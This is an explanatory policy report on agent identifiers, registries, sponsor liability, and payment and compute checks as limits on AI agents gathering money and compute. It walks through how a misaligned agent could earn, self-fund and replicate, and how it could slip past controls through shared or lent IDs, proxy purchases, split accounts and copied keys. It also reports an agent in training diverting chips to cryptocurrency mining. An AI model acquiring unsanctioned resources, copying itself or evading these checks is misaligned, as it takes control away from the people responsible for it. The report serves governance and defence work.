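# Identity, registration and financial controls on AI agents as a limit on resource acquisition

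## What an agent needs in order to gather money and computing power

Identity, registration and financial controls on AI agents are proposed rules and checks that would stop AI systems from accumulating money and computing power that no person or company is responsible for. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software. Agents already trade online, rent servers and run programs on them. The main concern behind the proposals is that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its developer and user did not intend, could use the accounts and tools that let it do useful work to pursue those goals too.

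Most of the proposals adapt older systems. Banks have to establish who their customers are, governments keep registers of companies, and an aircraft's tail number can be used to look up its maintenance history. The equivalents for agents are an agent identifier (a checkable label that links to facts such as who deployed the agent), a registry of agents or their providers, a sponsor (the person or company on record as legally answerable for the agent), and identity checks by firms that move money or sell compute. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that AI models run on.

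### Earning, holding, spending, copying

A developer could start an agent on a rented server and tell it to make money by writing small programs for clients. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent could come to cover its own costs and then copy itself.

The agent first has to earn money, which it can do by taking coding jobs on a freelance marketplace. The marketplace or a careful client can ask who is behind the seller's account. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made only about $200 in a week. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed about 2.5 percent of freelance projects, but those agents used an earlier generation of models, so the result is no guide to what agents can earn now.

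Next, the agent has to hold the money. Payment arrives over a payment rail, a system that moves money, such as a card network, a bank transfer scheme or a blockchain. If the money lands in a bank account, the bank must know whose account it is, and if the account belongs to a company, the office that registered the company may be able to ask who owns it. The agent might instead take payment in stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. It could keep them in a self-custodied wallet, a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever has its secret key. No firm runs such a wallet, so no firm asks who owns it, but the stablecoin's issuer and any exchange that converts it into dollars can still ask. Qu and colleagues expect agents to rely on cryptocurrency because an agent has no legal identity of its own to show a bank.

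Then come the bills. Qu and colleagues state the condition for self-funding as an inequality over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs cover running the model, outside software, servers and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. The company that sells access to the model and the company that rents out the server can both ask who is paying. At this stage they can also cut the agent off, because it is still a single instance (one running copy of an AI system with its own user and history of interaction) and depends on one host. If the host shuts the instance down, the agent stops, however much money is in its wallet.

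An agent can remove that weakness by copying itself. It rents a second machine, transfers its code, keys and memory, and starts a new instance there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more strictly, requiring the agent to reproduce its model weights too, the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves. If the copies buy their answers from a commercial model provider, that provider can cut them off. If they run an open-weight model, whose weights are public so that anyone with the hardware can run it, no model provider can cut them off, but whoever supplies the machine still can. Qu and colleagues give a second inequality for this stage, under which the agent's line persists if new copies come online faster than anyone takes the old ones down.

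Some people are trying to build the whole sequence on purpose. Sigil, the creator of the Automaton project, describes an agent that pays for its own machine under the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

### Why money and compute help with almost any goal

An agent working on a cure for a disease and an agent working on a fraud could both do more with a larger budget and more chips. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for many ends. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) draws on it for the "resource constraint thesis", which holds that agents need resources for whatever they are doing, and compute above all, because they cannot run without it. Writers on AI risk usually treat this need as a source of danger, but the paper points out that it also gives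 leverage to whoever can grant or withhold the resources. Every control on money or compute relies on that leverage.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent may likewise have several goals that limit how it pursues each one. Even a misaligned agent need not pursue everything that would help it. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned under the usual definitions, but nobody would expect it to seize a data centre.

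Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests formally whether power is a convergent goal. He models an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random, from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and rules none out. In this model, power is a convergent goal under several definitions of power. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked by how much power they give without knowing the agent's goals, so the result often predicts little. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

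Thorstad mainly targets the argument that AI will disempower humanity, which depends on agents pursuing power to a catastrophic degree. The case for controls on money and compute requires only that some agents would sometimes take resources nobody meant them to have.

Not all current systems seek more resources than their tasks require. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models in charge of a Linux machine for a total of 2,800 tasks and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including taking more resources than a task required. After correction against human judgements, the estimated rate for each model was between zero and about 5 percent. The detection method caught every instance of power-seeking that was explicitly prompted, so the low rates are unlikely to result from missed cases. However, the tasks were routine maintenance and did not give the agents a market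 in which to earn and spend money. At least one case has also occurred outside a planned test. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training at Alibaba diverted chips to cryptocurrency mining that no prompt had requested.

Low rates of resource-gathering are also less reassuring once agents can copy themselves. Copies that make money more efficiently or avoid detection better will tend to displace the others, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Resource-gatherers could then make up most of the population even if very few agents started out that way.

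### How a know-your-customer check works

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is how a firm meets its duty to establish who a customer is before serving them. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes the US banking version. It is a guide for examiners who inspect banks under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), from the FFIEC, the council through which US banking regulators agree on common standards.

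Before opening an account, the bank collects a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. It then verifies these details within a reasonable time, using documents such as a passport or other means, such as comparing the details with outside records. Where required, the bank also compares the name with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. The bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, though it need not be certain, and it can check riskier accounts more thoroughly. If it cannot form that belief, it must follow written procedures, which include deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. In some circumstances, a bank may rely on a check that another regulated institution has already made.

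The bank then monitors the account. If a sudden run of transfers does not fit the customer's stated business, the bank may ask questions, file a report or close the account. It also keeps the customer's identifying information and a record of how that information was verified, so investigators can later connect a payment to a name.

The name a bank verifies when someone opens an account belongs to a person or a company, never to an agent. The bank learns from this check who opened the account, but not whether a person or a piece of software will be giving the instructions a year later. Only monitoring could reveal that. A person who opens an account and hands it to an agent has therefore passed the check, and the bank has someone to hold responsible. Arbel and colleagues liken know-your-customer (KYC) checks to "thin" identification, which ties each AI action to some human principal.

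### Four cases

How far any control reaches depends on who runs the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes agents run by a deployer, an organisation that runs AI systems for users, from agents that users run themselves. Two more cases matter for resource acquisition: an agent that nobody is responsible for and a group of agents acting together.

A hosted agent runs on a provider's systems for a user whose account the provider knows. All the controls can apply to it. The provider can attach an identifier to each instance, list the agent in a registry, keep logs and switch the agent off. The user can act as its sponsor.

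A user-run agent operates on machines that its user owns or rents. It has no deployer to issue an identifier, so the user would have to request one. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for this, modeled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, but they leave the details open. The user can still be held legally liable, and banks can still check the user's identity. A compute check applies only if the user rents the hardware.

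An unsponsored agent has no identifiable person or company behind it, so nobody can be held liable as its sponsor. The developer may have died, lost interest or released the agent anonymously as an experiment. Identifiers and registries help only where a firm turns away agents that lack a valid entry. Firms that carry out payment and compute checks can still stop such an agent.

A population of agents may contain members of all these kinds, and it is hard to tell that they belong together. A spending limit on each account does little to restrain a population with a thousand accounts. Chan and colleagues propose linking each new instance's identifier to the instance that created it, though users could avoid some of these links. Qu and colleagues describe copies that share one wallet, copies with a wallet each, and a mixed arrangement in which each copy pays part of its surplus into a common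 fund. A shared wallet, unlike separate ones, leaves a central point at which someone can cut off the money.

| Control | Step it would block | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Earning and spending, where firms refuse agents without one | Marketplaces, payment firms, sellers of compute |
| Agent registry | The same steps, where firms check the identifier against the list | A public office or industry body, with the same firms |
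| Sponsor liability | No step directly; it gives the sponsor a reason to intervene at any of them | Courts and regulators |
| Payment check | Holding and moving money | Banks, card networks, stablecoin issuers, exchanges |
| Compute check | Buying compute and starting copies on rented machines | Cloud companies and other sellers of compute |

### Tracing, deterrence and prevention

Arguments about these controls often run together three aims that call for different things.

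Tracing means finding out which agent caused a harm and who was behind that agent. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents to make scam telephone calls. The telephone company logs each sub-agent's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. This requires little more than good records. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identifiers "cannot wholly prevent undesirable behavior", and they recommend that services still admit instances without them, perhaps at a limited rate. Such a scheme could work well for investigators but hardly slow an agent that is quietly saving money.

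Legal liability can lead sponsors to choose, instruct and supervise their agents with care only if they expect to pay for what the agents do. That requires tracing an agent to the person responsible, but Arbel and colleagues note that this person may be dead, abroad, hard to find or unable to pay. Even a careful and solvent sponsor cannot watch every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent. This is part of their argument for the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run, whose own assets would be at stake. Holding sponsors liable also does nothing about an agent whose sponsor has gone.

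Prevention means that the agent never gets the money or the compute. Someone has to refuse a transaction before it happens, and other sellers have to refuse it too, or the agent will buy from them instead. A suspicious activity report is not prevention by itself, because the bank may file it after the money has moved. Qu and colleagues favour preventive measures, such as watching for unusual patterns in the automated renting of servers, but they doubt that central control can do more than make self-funding agents rarer. Making them rarer may still be very useful. An agent that has to pay a premium for anonymous servers, or that loses part of its income whenever a firm closes an account, must earn more to break even and has less left to spend on copies of itself.

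## Identifiers that tie an agent's actions to a responsible party

A website that catches an agent sending spam can cancel its access and block its IP address, but the agent can then open an account at another website that has no record of the ban. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) points out that the labels agents carry today do not follow them from one service to another. An access token usually belongs to a user or a device and works at a single service. User accounts separate the activity of different users, but not that of two agents working for the same user. An agent can send the name of a well-known AI system with its requests, but an attacker can send the same name.

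If an agent carried the same identifier on every website, each site could use it to report the agent to the deployer. The deployer would receive several complaints about a single instance, investigate, and shut it down if necessary. This would work even if the user was running many agents and not watching any of them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a commercial reason. People may be readier to do business with an agent if they know whom to pursue when something goes wrong, just as passengers are readier to get into a stranger's car when a ride-hailing company has verified the driver. The paper uses the term "identity binding" for verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. In one example of the harm that anonymous accounts allow, someone defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music synthetically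 and streaming it from fake accounts.

Identifiers might spread without a law. Encrypted web connections became normal without a central body enforcing them, partly because browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked them. Large companies could similarly encourage identifiers by limiting their dealings with agents that lack them. Governments could also require identifiers at the most consequential services. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where agents make financial transactions or contact people.

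### What an ID contains

In the 2024 proposal, an ID consists of an identifier and some attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which in the simplest version has one part for the AI system and another for the particular instance. The attributes can include any information that helps someone decide whether to deal with the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers begin with three: a system card (a document describing what the system can do and how it performed in tests), a database of past incidents, and links to the IDs of parent and child instances. An ID could also name the deployer or include an auditor's certificate.

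Different parties can see different attributes. A company renting out servers might see the deployer's name and the incident record, while only a government authority could obtain the user's name. Under this proposal, a bank that makes a payment for an agent should pass the agent's ID to the recipient.

### Three attacks on an ID

Someone who receives an ID can rely on it only if it arrived unaltered, its stated author wrote it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the author is trustworthy. Attackers can undermine each of the first three conditions, and most defences against these attacks use digital signatures.

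To sign an ID, its author needs a pair of linked numbers called keys. The author keeps one key secret and publishes the other. Software combines the secret key with the text of the ID to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the published key. The check fails if a single character of the text has changed, or if someone made the signature with a different secret key. A valid signature therefore shows who signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true.

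In tampering, an attacker changes the ID on its way from the author to the recipient. The encrypted connections that websites already use prevent this. In ID spoofing, the attacker writes a new ID and attributes it to a reputable deployer. If deployers sign their IDs, the recipient can detect the forgery, as long as it knows which published key is the deployer's. A trusted third party can vouch for the key, as certificate authorities do for websites.

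Instance spoofing, in which an attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent, is harder to stop. The signature is still valid because the deployer did write the ID's text. The defence is to tie the ID to what the agent sends, and Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other content came from. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a newer method in which the agent uses its own secret key to sign each request. The signature covers details such as the time and a number that the agent uses only once, so an attacker who records a request cannot reuse it.

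That defence fails if someone obtains the agent's key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and other companies, would forbid the language model inside an agent from accessing the agent's credentials. The software around the model would use them instead, so nobody could trick the model into revealing them.

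A signature cannot establish that the author deserves trust, which is the fourth condition. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did none of the checks it claimed. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

Even a genuine ID from an honest author does not show what an agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues observe that current methods authenticate the "container" (the token or certificate) but not the model's weights, instructions or intentions. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a partial remedy that ties the operator to the agent through a biometric check and uses the program itself as the identity, so that substituted code fails verification. This helps more against an impostor than against a misaligned agent, whose code may be exactly what its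 operator installed.

### Permissions that a person can sign and withdraw

A seller can use an ID to identify an agent, but not to check whether the agent may spend someone's money. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed permission to show this. The proposal builds on two existing protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings from an airline, for example, and OpenID Connect adds information about who that person is.

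The user logs in with an identity provider, a service that other websites already trust to confirm who people are, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the identity records of both the user and the agent and can set out what the agent may do. The token also includes an expiry time or an address where others can check whether the user has withdrawn it. A service that receives a request from the agent checks all of this before acting on it.

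Users can already write limits into an agent's instructions, but the agent may misread them, and an attacker may insert text that overrides them. South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce the important limits, so that those limits hold even when the agent is misaligned. This works best for things that software can list, such as files, websites and accounts. For example, software can easily check whether an agent is renting servers from one named company, but not whether an action is needed for a marketing campaign. The software could ask the user about doubtful cases, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

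### An agent with a $100 limit

Suppose a film studio gives its agent a credential to spend up to $100 on renting compute for rendering by the end of the month. The agent asks a cloud company for a machine that costs $60. The company's software checks the studio's signature, confirms that the studio has not withdrawn the credential, and rents out the machine. A day later the agent asks for a second machine at $70. Only $40 is left, so the software refuses, whatever reasons the agent gives.

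This works only if someone keeps a running total. If two copies of the agent each ask for $60 at the same moment, the software might approve both requests before it records either, and the studio would owe $120. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this. Before issuing a credential good for a single purchase, it sets the money aside, checking the amount against a limit for each transaction and a limit for the total. If the studio allows the agent to buy from ten cloud companies, all ten have to consult the same total.

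Sub-agents make the accounting harder. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace a permission back to the person who first gave it. The usual principle that an agent can pass on only the same permission or a narrower one also does not cap total spending. Ten sub-agents with $100 permissions could spend $1,000 between them unless every purchase counted against the studio's $100.

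The studio now sees the refused request in its records, cannot explain it and revokes the credential. Sellers that check for revocations will then turn the agent away, but those that don't may accept the credential until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically, so that the studio can cut the agent off by stopping the renewals. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) calls the time between a revocation and the expiry of the last valid token the "staleness window". If credentials last an hour, the agent can use a revoked one for at most an hour.

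Revoking the credential does not by itself shut down the $60 machine or remove copies the agent has already made elsewhere. It also affects only what the studio granted. If the agent has earned $500 in cryptocurrency from a client and finds a seller that accepts it without a credential, the $100 limit does not restrict that purchase. Google, Visa and other firms are building signed permissions or agent authentication into payment protocols, which would bring more purchases under such checks.

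### A different name for each counterparty

The studio may not want to reveal its identity to every company its agent deals with. It can use pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which give each company a different label for the same customer. In an example from SpruceID's *What Are Pairwise Identifiers?*, an employer knows someone as X and an insurer knows the same person as Y. Each sees the same label every time, so it can keep a record of its own dealings with that person, but if the two compare databases, they find no label in common.

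Someone still has to be able to connect the labels to the studio. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that holds the real identity and reveals it when needed, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. They don't specify who could request the identity or on what grounds. The intermediary could also disclose less, such as only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

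This arrangement makes accumulation harder to limit because it hides total purchases as well as names. Two cloud companies serving the same agent cannot discover that they share a customer. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025), on pseudonyms for the European Union's digital identity wallet, describes a cap of one or a few pseudonyms per person on each platform. This cap would stop one sponsor from posing as a thousand customers of a single cloud company. The sponsor could still be one customer at each of a thousand companies, and only the intermediary could add up the purchases.

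Designers disagree about how much of this privacy agents should have. In *AGTP Identifier Chain*, Hood (2026) links every agent to an owner and tells compliant services to refuse any agent whose ID they cannot look up. But the design allows owners to use pseudonyms, and an owner can use several owner IDs to keep different agents' activities separate. An agent with no traceable owner gets the lowest trust level but can still take part.

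Drake argues that the reasons for protecting people's anonymity, such as free political speech, do not apply to machines. Drake's design normally makes an agent permanently recognisable as the same agent everywhere, but it makes a human operator optional, so a seller could recognise an agent and still have nobody to hold responsible. For sponsor liability, a pseudonym that can be traced to a solvent company would be more useful than a permanent public name with no one behind it.

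### Copies, branches and mergers

A passport works partly because a person has one body, but agents can split, merge and restart from saved copies. An agent ID scheme therefore needs rules about when a new agent begins.

Chan and colleagues suggest when an agent should get a new ID. If a user regenerates an answer and continues the conversation from both versions, the result is two agents with a shared past. Each should have its own ID with a link to the original, because the two can behave differently from then on. An agent made by merging two others should also get a new ID, since the originals may keep running alongside it. An agent that a user reloads from a saved state should keep its old ID, because its earlier incidents still help predict its behaviour. Further training changes the part of the identifier that stands for the system.

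These rules depend on someone noticing the change. A deployer can tell when a user presses a "new chat" button, but not necessarily when the user pastes an old conversation into a new one or writes a program that combines the answers of two hosted agents. The deployer could search for similarities between a user's inputs, though Chan and colleagues think such invasive methods may suit only high-stakes uses. If users run the agents themselves, there is no deployer to notice the change.

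Copying also reopens the problem of instance spoofing. According to Otsuka and colleagues, anyone can copy a model, a program or an access key indefinitely, and nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies. An agent that copies itself and its signing key therefore creates a second agent that passes the same checks, without an outside attacker having to steal anything.

Drake would tie each identity to a security chip whose key nobody can extract, so a thousand identities would require a thousand devices. This raises the cost of an identity but does not limit the number of agents, because several copies of an agent could share one device's identity. The design also admits agents without such hardware at a lower level of trust.

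A spending limit can partly avoid the question of what counts as one agent. If every copy's purchases count toward a single sponsor's total, the same limit applies whether the sponsor has one agent or fifty. But this works only if there is a sponsor and every copy uses that sponsor's credentials.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Encrypted connections, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and the World Wide Web Consortium's format for signed credentials are established standards. Giving each running program a short-lived certificate is also an established practice, which large companies use inside their own systems. None of these standards by itself connects an agent to a responsible person across many services and several steps of delegation.

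The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has taken one step towards filling this gap. One of its working groups adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, meaning that it agreed to develop the text, and by September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced it. The IETF has not approved the text as a standard, and the July version described how to combine existing protocols instead of defining new ones.

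Other IETF drafts have much less standing, because individuals can post them without any group's agreement and they lapse after six months unless renewed. These include Hood's draft, which expires on 3 December 2026, and Drake's, which expires on 24 November 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is another, and covers evidence of a user's consent and delegation through several agents.

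In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still consulting on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is a draft concept paper for a NIST project. The project would demonstrate identity methods for agents in businesses and produce a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk on NIST's next steps.

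The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of codes that identify companies in financial transactions. In August it outlined "Agent Mandate Credentials", which an agent could use to prove which organisation it acts for and what authority it has (GLEIF, 2026). Of the industry proposals, this comes closest to a sponsor's signature that a seller could check.

Practice lags behind all of this. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 percent of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, a seller cannot tell them apart, and the company cannot revoke one agent's access without revoking access for the others.

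Much of the standards work also assumes that a company wants to manage agents it knows it has. An agent that has left its operator's systems, or never had an operator, will not ask for a credential. The standards affect such an agent only if sellers refuse customers who lack one.

### Agents without an ID

Chan and colleagues, who proposed IDs, would still have sellers let in agents without them, because they were unsure of the wider effects of IDs and worried that users might have to give up privacy to avoid being shut out.

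They also acknowledged two ways around a stricter rule. One agent could lend its ID to another, although the lender would risk its reputation. Or an agent with a valid ID could buy something for an agent without one, as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager. Compute is easy to pass on this way because whoever rents a server can share the login.

Their advice works better for tracing an agent's actions than for limiting the resources it acquires. Suppose a cloud company lets customers without an ID rent $50 of compute a day. An agent with 20 accounts can rent $1,000 a day there, and another $1,000 a day from the next company with the same policy. The limit works only if the company can tell that the 20 accounts belong to the same agent, which is what IDs were meant to show.

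The 2024 proposal does allow exceptions. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial services could require IDs for large transactions, and that a telephone company could require one before connecting an agent's calls. By the same reasoning, sellers of large amounts of compute could require IDs while most of the internet stayed open. A threshold based on size would still give agents a reason to split their purchases. Chan and colleagues also see a risk that agents without IDs could be severely disadvantaged, but that would be the intended effect of a policy against agents accumulating resources without a sponsor.

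A rule that applies only to agents is also weak because the seller has to know that the customer is an agent. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues note that ordinary software has no IDs, so a service that deals with both agents and ordinary software cannot reject every program without one. They suggest tests like the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines, but only as a stopgap, and they describe the existing puzzles as unreliable. An agent that shows no ID and passes for a human would escape the rule. To turn away unsponsored agents reliably, a seller would have to ask every customer, including humans, for proof of identity.

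## Compulsory registration with a human sponsor

A customer who buys faulty goods from an agent needs someone to sue. An ID could help the customer find that person, but under most of the proposals so far a seller may still deal with agents that have none. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024), Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, proposes a legal requirement to register agents. She points out that people have to show identification to get a job, and that anyone starting a business has to register its name, its address and someone to sue if it breaks the rules. An agent can start trading without any of this. Her register would name a person or company legally responsible for each agent, and everyone who trades with an agent would have to check its entry.

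*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) develops the comparison with companies. The public record gives an address for a company's legal papers and names someone to receive them, so a person with a claim against the company does not have to track down its shareholders. A register of agents would provide the same information to a supplier that has a contract with an agent but does not know whose agent it is. Hadfield thinks the register has to be public. A private one can manage relations only between its members, and the person an agent harms may not be a member.

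Hadfield's main concern is keeping courts and markets working, but a duty to check registration would also limit the resources that unregistered agents could acquire. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may work in the country, and so do banks that open accounts for businesses without checking their registration. If marketplaces, banks and cloud companies had to check agents' registration in the same way, an unregistered agent would have trouble earning money, holding it and spending it on compute. A government could also cancel the registration of an agent that broke the law. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" because nobody could lawfully trade with the agent afterwards, though its software might keep running.

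Supporters of registration also compare agents to cars, which carry a unique number that can be traced to an owner. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a police officer can see that a car has no number plate, but a seller may not be able to tell that a customer is an agent.

### What a register would contain

Hadfield's minimum is an identity for the agent and the name of someone who answers for it. Other designs add money, documents or privacy.

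*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register with three levels. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with protections such as limited liability to encourage sponsors to register. Courts could still "pierce the veil" and hold a sponsor personally liable for abusing the arrangement. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for people with claims, and a dispute-resolution contract that both lawyers and software can read. Werbach expects insurers to use the information in the register, and sponsors to register to get insurance, without any government forcing them to. That could work well for businesses that want customers to trust their agents, but it gives people who want to keep their agents hidden no reason to register.

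Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, focus on the agent's authority. They observe that today's protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the act or whether that person had the right to give the permission. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture registers each agent as a legal object linked to at least one identified person or company. Cryptography ties the agent to documents that define its authority, and software checks each act against those documents and the law in force at that moment. The film studio in the earlier example could use such a document to state which of its managers may let an agent commit the studio's money.

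Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a lighter design, produced in August 2026 by a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. It uses the pairwise pseudonyms described earlier, with a third-party registry as the intermediary that can trace an agent to its sponsor. They think agents might have to provide more information before opening bank accounts or renting AI chips, the steps that matter most for accumulation. But the workshop's design needs no new law, and a seller may "ignore identity entirely", which Hadfield's own proposal would penalise.

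Some writers doubt that anyone can plan such a system in advance. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues for adapting agency law, the law on people who act for others, step by step in a new kind of court or arbitration venue. This would not fully replace registration, because agency law decides what a principal owes for an agent's acts, but a claimant still has to find the principal.

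### How liability could restrain an agent

An employer can offer an employee a bonus, supervise the work, and dismiss or sue the employee if it goes badly. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that these methods work poorly on AI agents. An agent does not by default care about a fine or a prison sentence. Developers could train it to value its own money, but then its interests might conflict with its user's. The law therefore has to hold people and companies liable, in the hope that they will restrain the agent.

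Kolt would allocate that cost according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. It might fall on the developer, the company that deploys the agent or the user. If liability depended on control, a sponsor could escape it by not controlling the agent. Kolt prefers a rule of agency law that makes principals liable if they were negligent in choosing, training or supervising an agent.

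A simple calculation shows when liability gives a sponsor reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the yearly probability of some harm by Δp. The harm would cost its victims L, the sponsor could pay at most W, and a victim who sues has a chance q of finding the sponsor and winning. A sponsor who cares only about money will take the precaution if

c < Δp × q × min(L, W)

Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $500,000 of damage, and a monitoring service that costs $3,000 a year would halve that chance. A rich sponsor whom victims always find would save an average of $5,000 a year in damages, so they would buy the service. If victims find the sponsor only a quarter of the time, the saving drops to $1,250 and the sponsor would not buy it. Registration raises q, the chance that victims find the sponsor, but it doesn't change W, the amount the sponsor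 has to lose. A sponsor with only $20,000 to lose would save just $200 a year by buying the service, even if victims always found them.

Insurance could turn the same incentive into limits on the agent. An insurer that expects to pay $10,000 a year in claims will charge at least that much, but may offer a discount if the sponsor caps the agent's spending, keeps logs and forbids it to start copies of itself. A sponsor who would never have thought of these measures might adopt them for the discount.

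Sponsor liability restrains harm, but accumulating resources may harm nobody. An agent that earns $50,000 by honest work and spends it on servers has given no one grounds to sue. Its sponsor may welcome this, especially if the money legally belongs to the sponsor. Liability limits such an agent only if the sponsor or insurer worries about what it might do later with more resources. A rule meant to limit accumulation would have to apply before any damage occurs, for example by requiring a larger bond as the agent's spending grows.

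Lawyers also disagree about whether sponsors would be liable for behaviour that nobody predicted. Hadfield expects courts to have trouble holding people responsible for their agents' strange acts, since the law usually blames people only for what they should have foreseen. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Blycha and colleagues read existing law more strictly. They argue that a harm is foreseeable if people could have expected harm of that kind, even if nobody could have guessed exactly how it would happen, and that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have put sponsors on notice. This may apply to resource-taking, because an agent in training at Alibaba has already diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency. A sponsor whose agent rents servers without permission would find it hard to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

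A legislature could make sponsors strictly liable, so that they pay for harm whether or not it was foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues warn that without better records and a way to insure the risk, strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all.

### Poor, foreign, deceived and missing sponsors

A register that accepts any adult as a sponsor attracts people with no assets to lose. Someone in debt could take a fee to sponsor a hundred agents, and victims could easily find that person but would recover nothing. Compulsory insurance or Werbach's bond would help, because the money would be set aside before the agent started trading. But a $10,000 bond is too small for an agent that has built up a business worth $1 million. Limiting the number of agents per sponsor would make paid sponsors more expensive to recruit, but it would also hinder honest companies that run thousands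 of agents.

A foreign sponsor may be rich but beyond the reach of local courts. American states usually require a company from elsewhere to name a local representative who accepts legal papers when it is sued, and Hadfield suggests a similar rule for agents. The rule would let a lawsuit begin, but the representative does not have to pay the judgment, and a victim may need a foreign court to collect. Refusing to deal with unregistered agents works better, because a cloud company can turn them away wherever their sponsors live. Hadfield makes a similar point about AI models. If buyers had to check that a model was registered, a country could regulate foreign developers by controlling access to its market.

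Even an honest, solvent sponsor may be wrong about what the agent is doing. Kolt explains that monitoring is hard because agents work fast and in large numbers, and some of their decisions are difficult to judge even afterwards. Other AI systems may help with monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways. In companies, the sponsor may not know that the agent exists. According to Blycha and colleagues, directors are often unaware that their staff use agents without approval. Liability gives these sponsors a reason to check for problems, but they still need to know where to look. Bank statements and cloud bills are a good start, because a misaligned agent can falsify its own reports more easily than another company's records.

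Liability cannot deter a sponsor who has died or gone out of business. Registration could still restrain the agent left behind if entries, like vehicle registrations, expired unless a living sponsor renewed them, and if sellers had to check for expiry. An agent that never registered has no entry to cancel, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among the limits of their design. They warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability.

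### Bills and rules in late 2026

None of the main bills and rules would create the system Hadfield describes, in which every agent that trades on its own has a registered sponsor and every seller has to check for one.

| Scheme | Status | Unregistered agents | Agents' money and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, United States | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 | Large platforms may refuse them | Duties when handling a user's financial accounts; no rule on renting compute |
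| Stop Rogue AI Act, United States | Introduced in the House in September 2026 | Standards for finding agents on an organisation's own network | Neither |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, United States | Introduced in July 2026 | Web crawlers would have to identify themselves; no register | Neither |
| Agent code, Estonia | Cabinet approved the bill in November 2026 | Still allowed, since registration is optional | No limit on either |
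| Algorithm and chatbot registration, China | In force | Registers cover services, not individual agents | Neither |
| AI Act, European Union | In force, with duties applying in stages | No register of individual agents | No limit on what agents buy |

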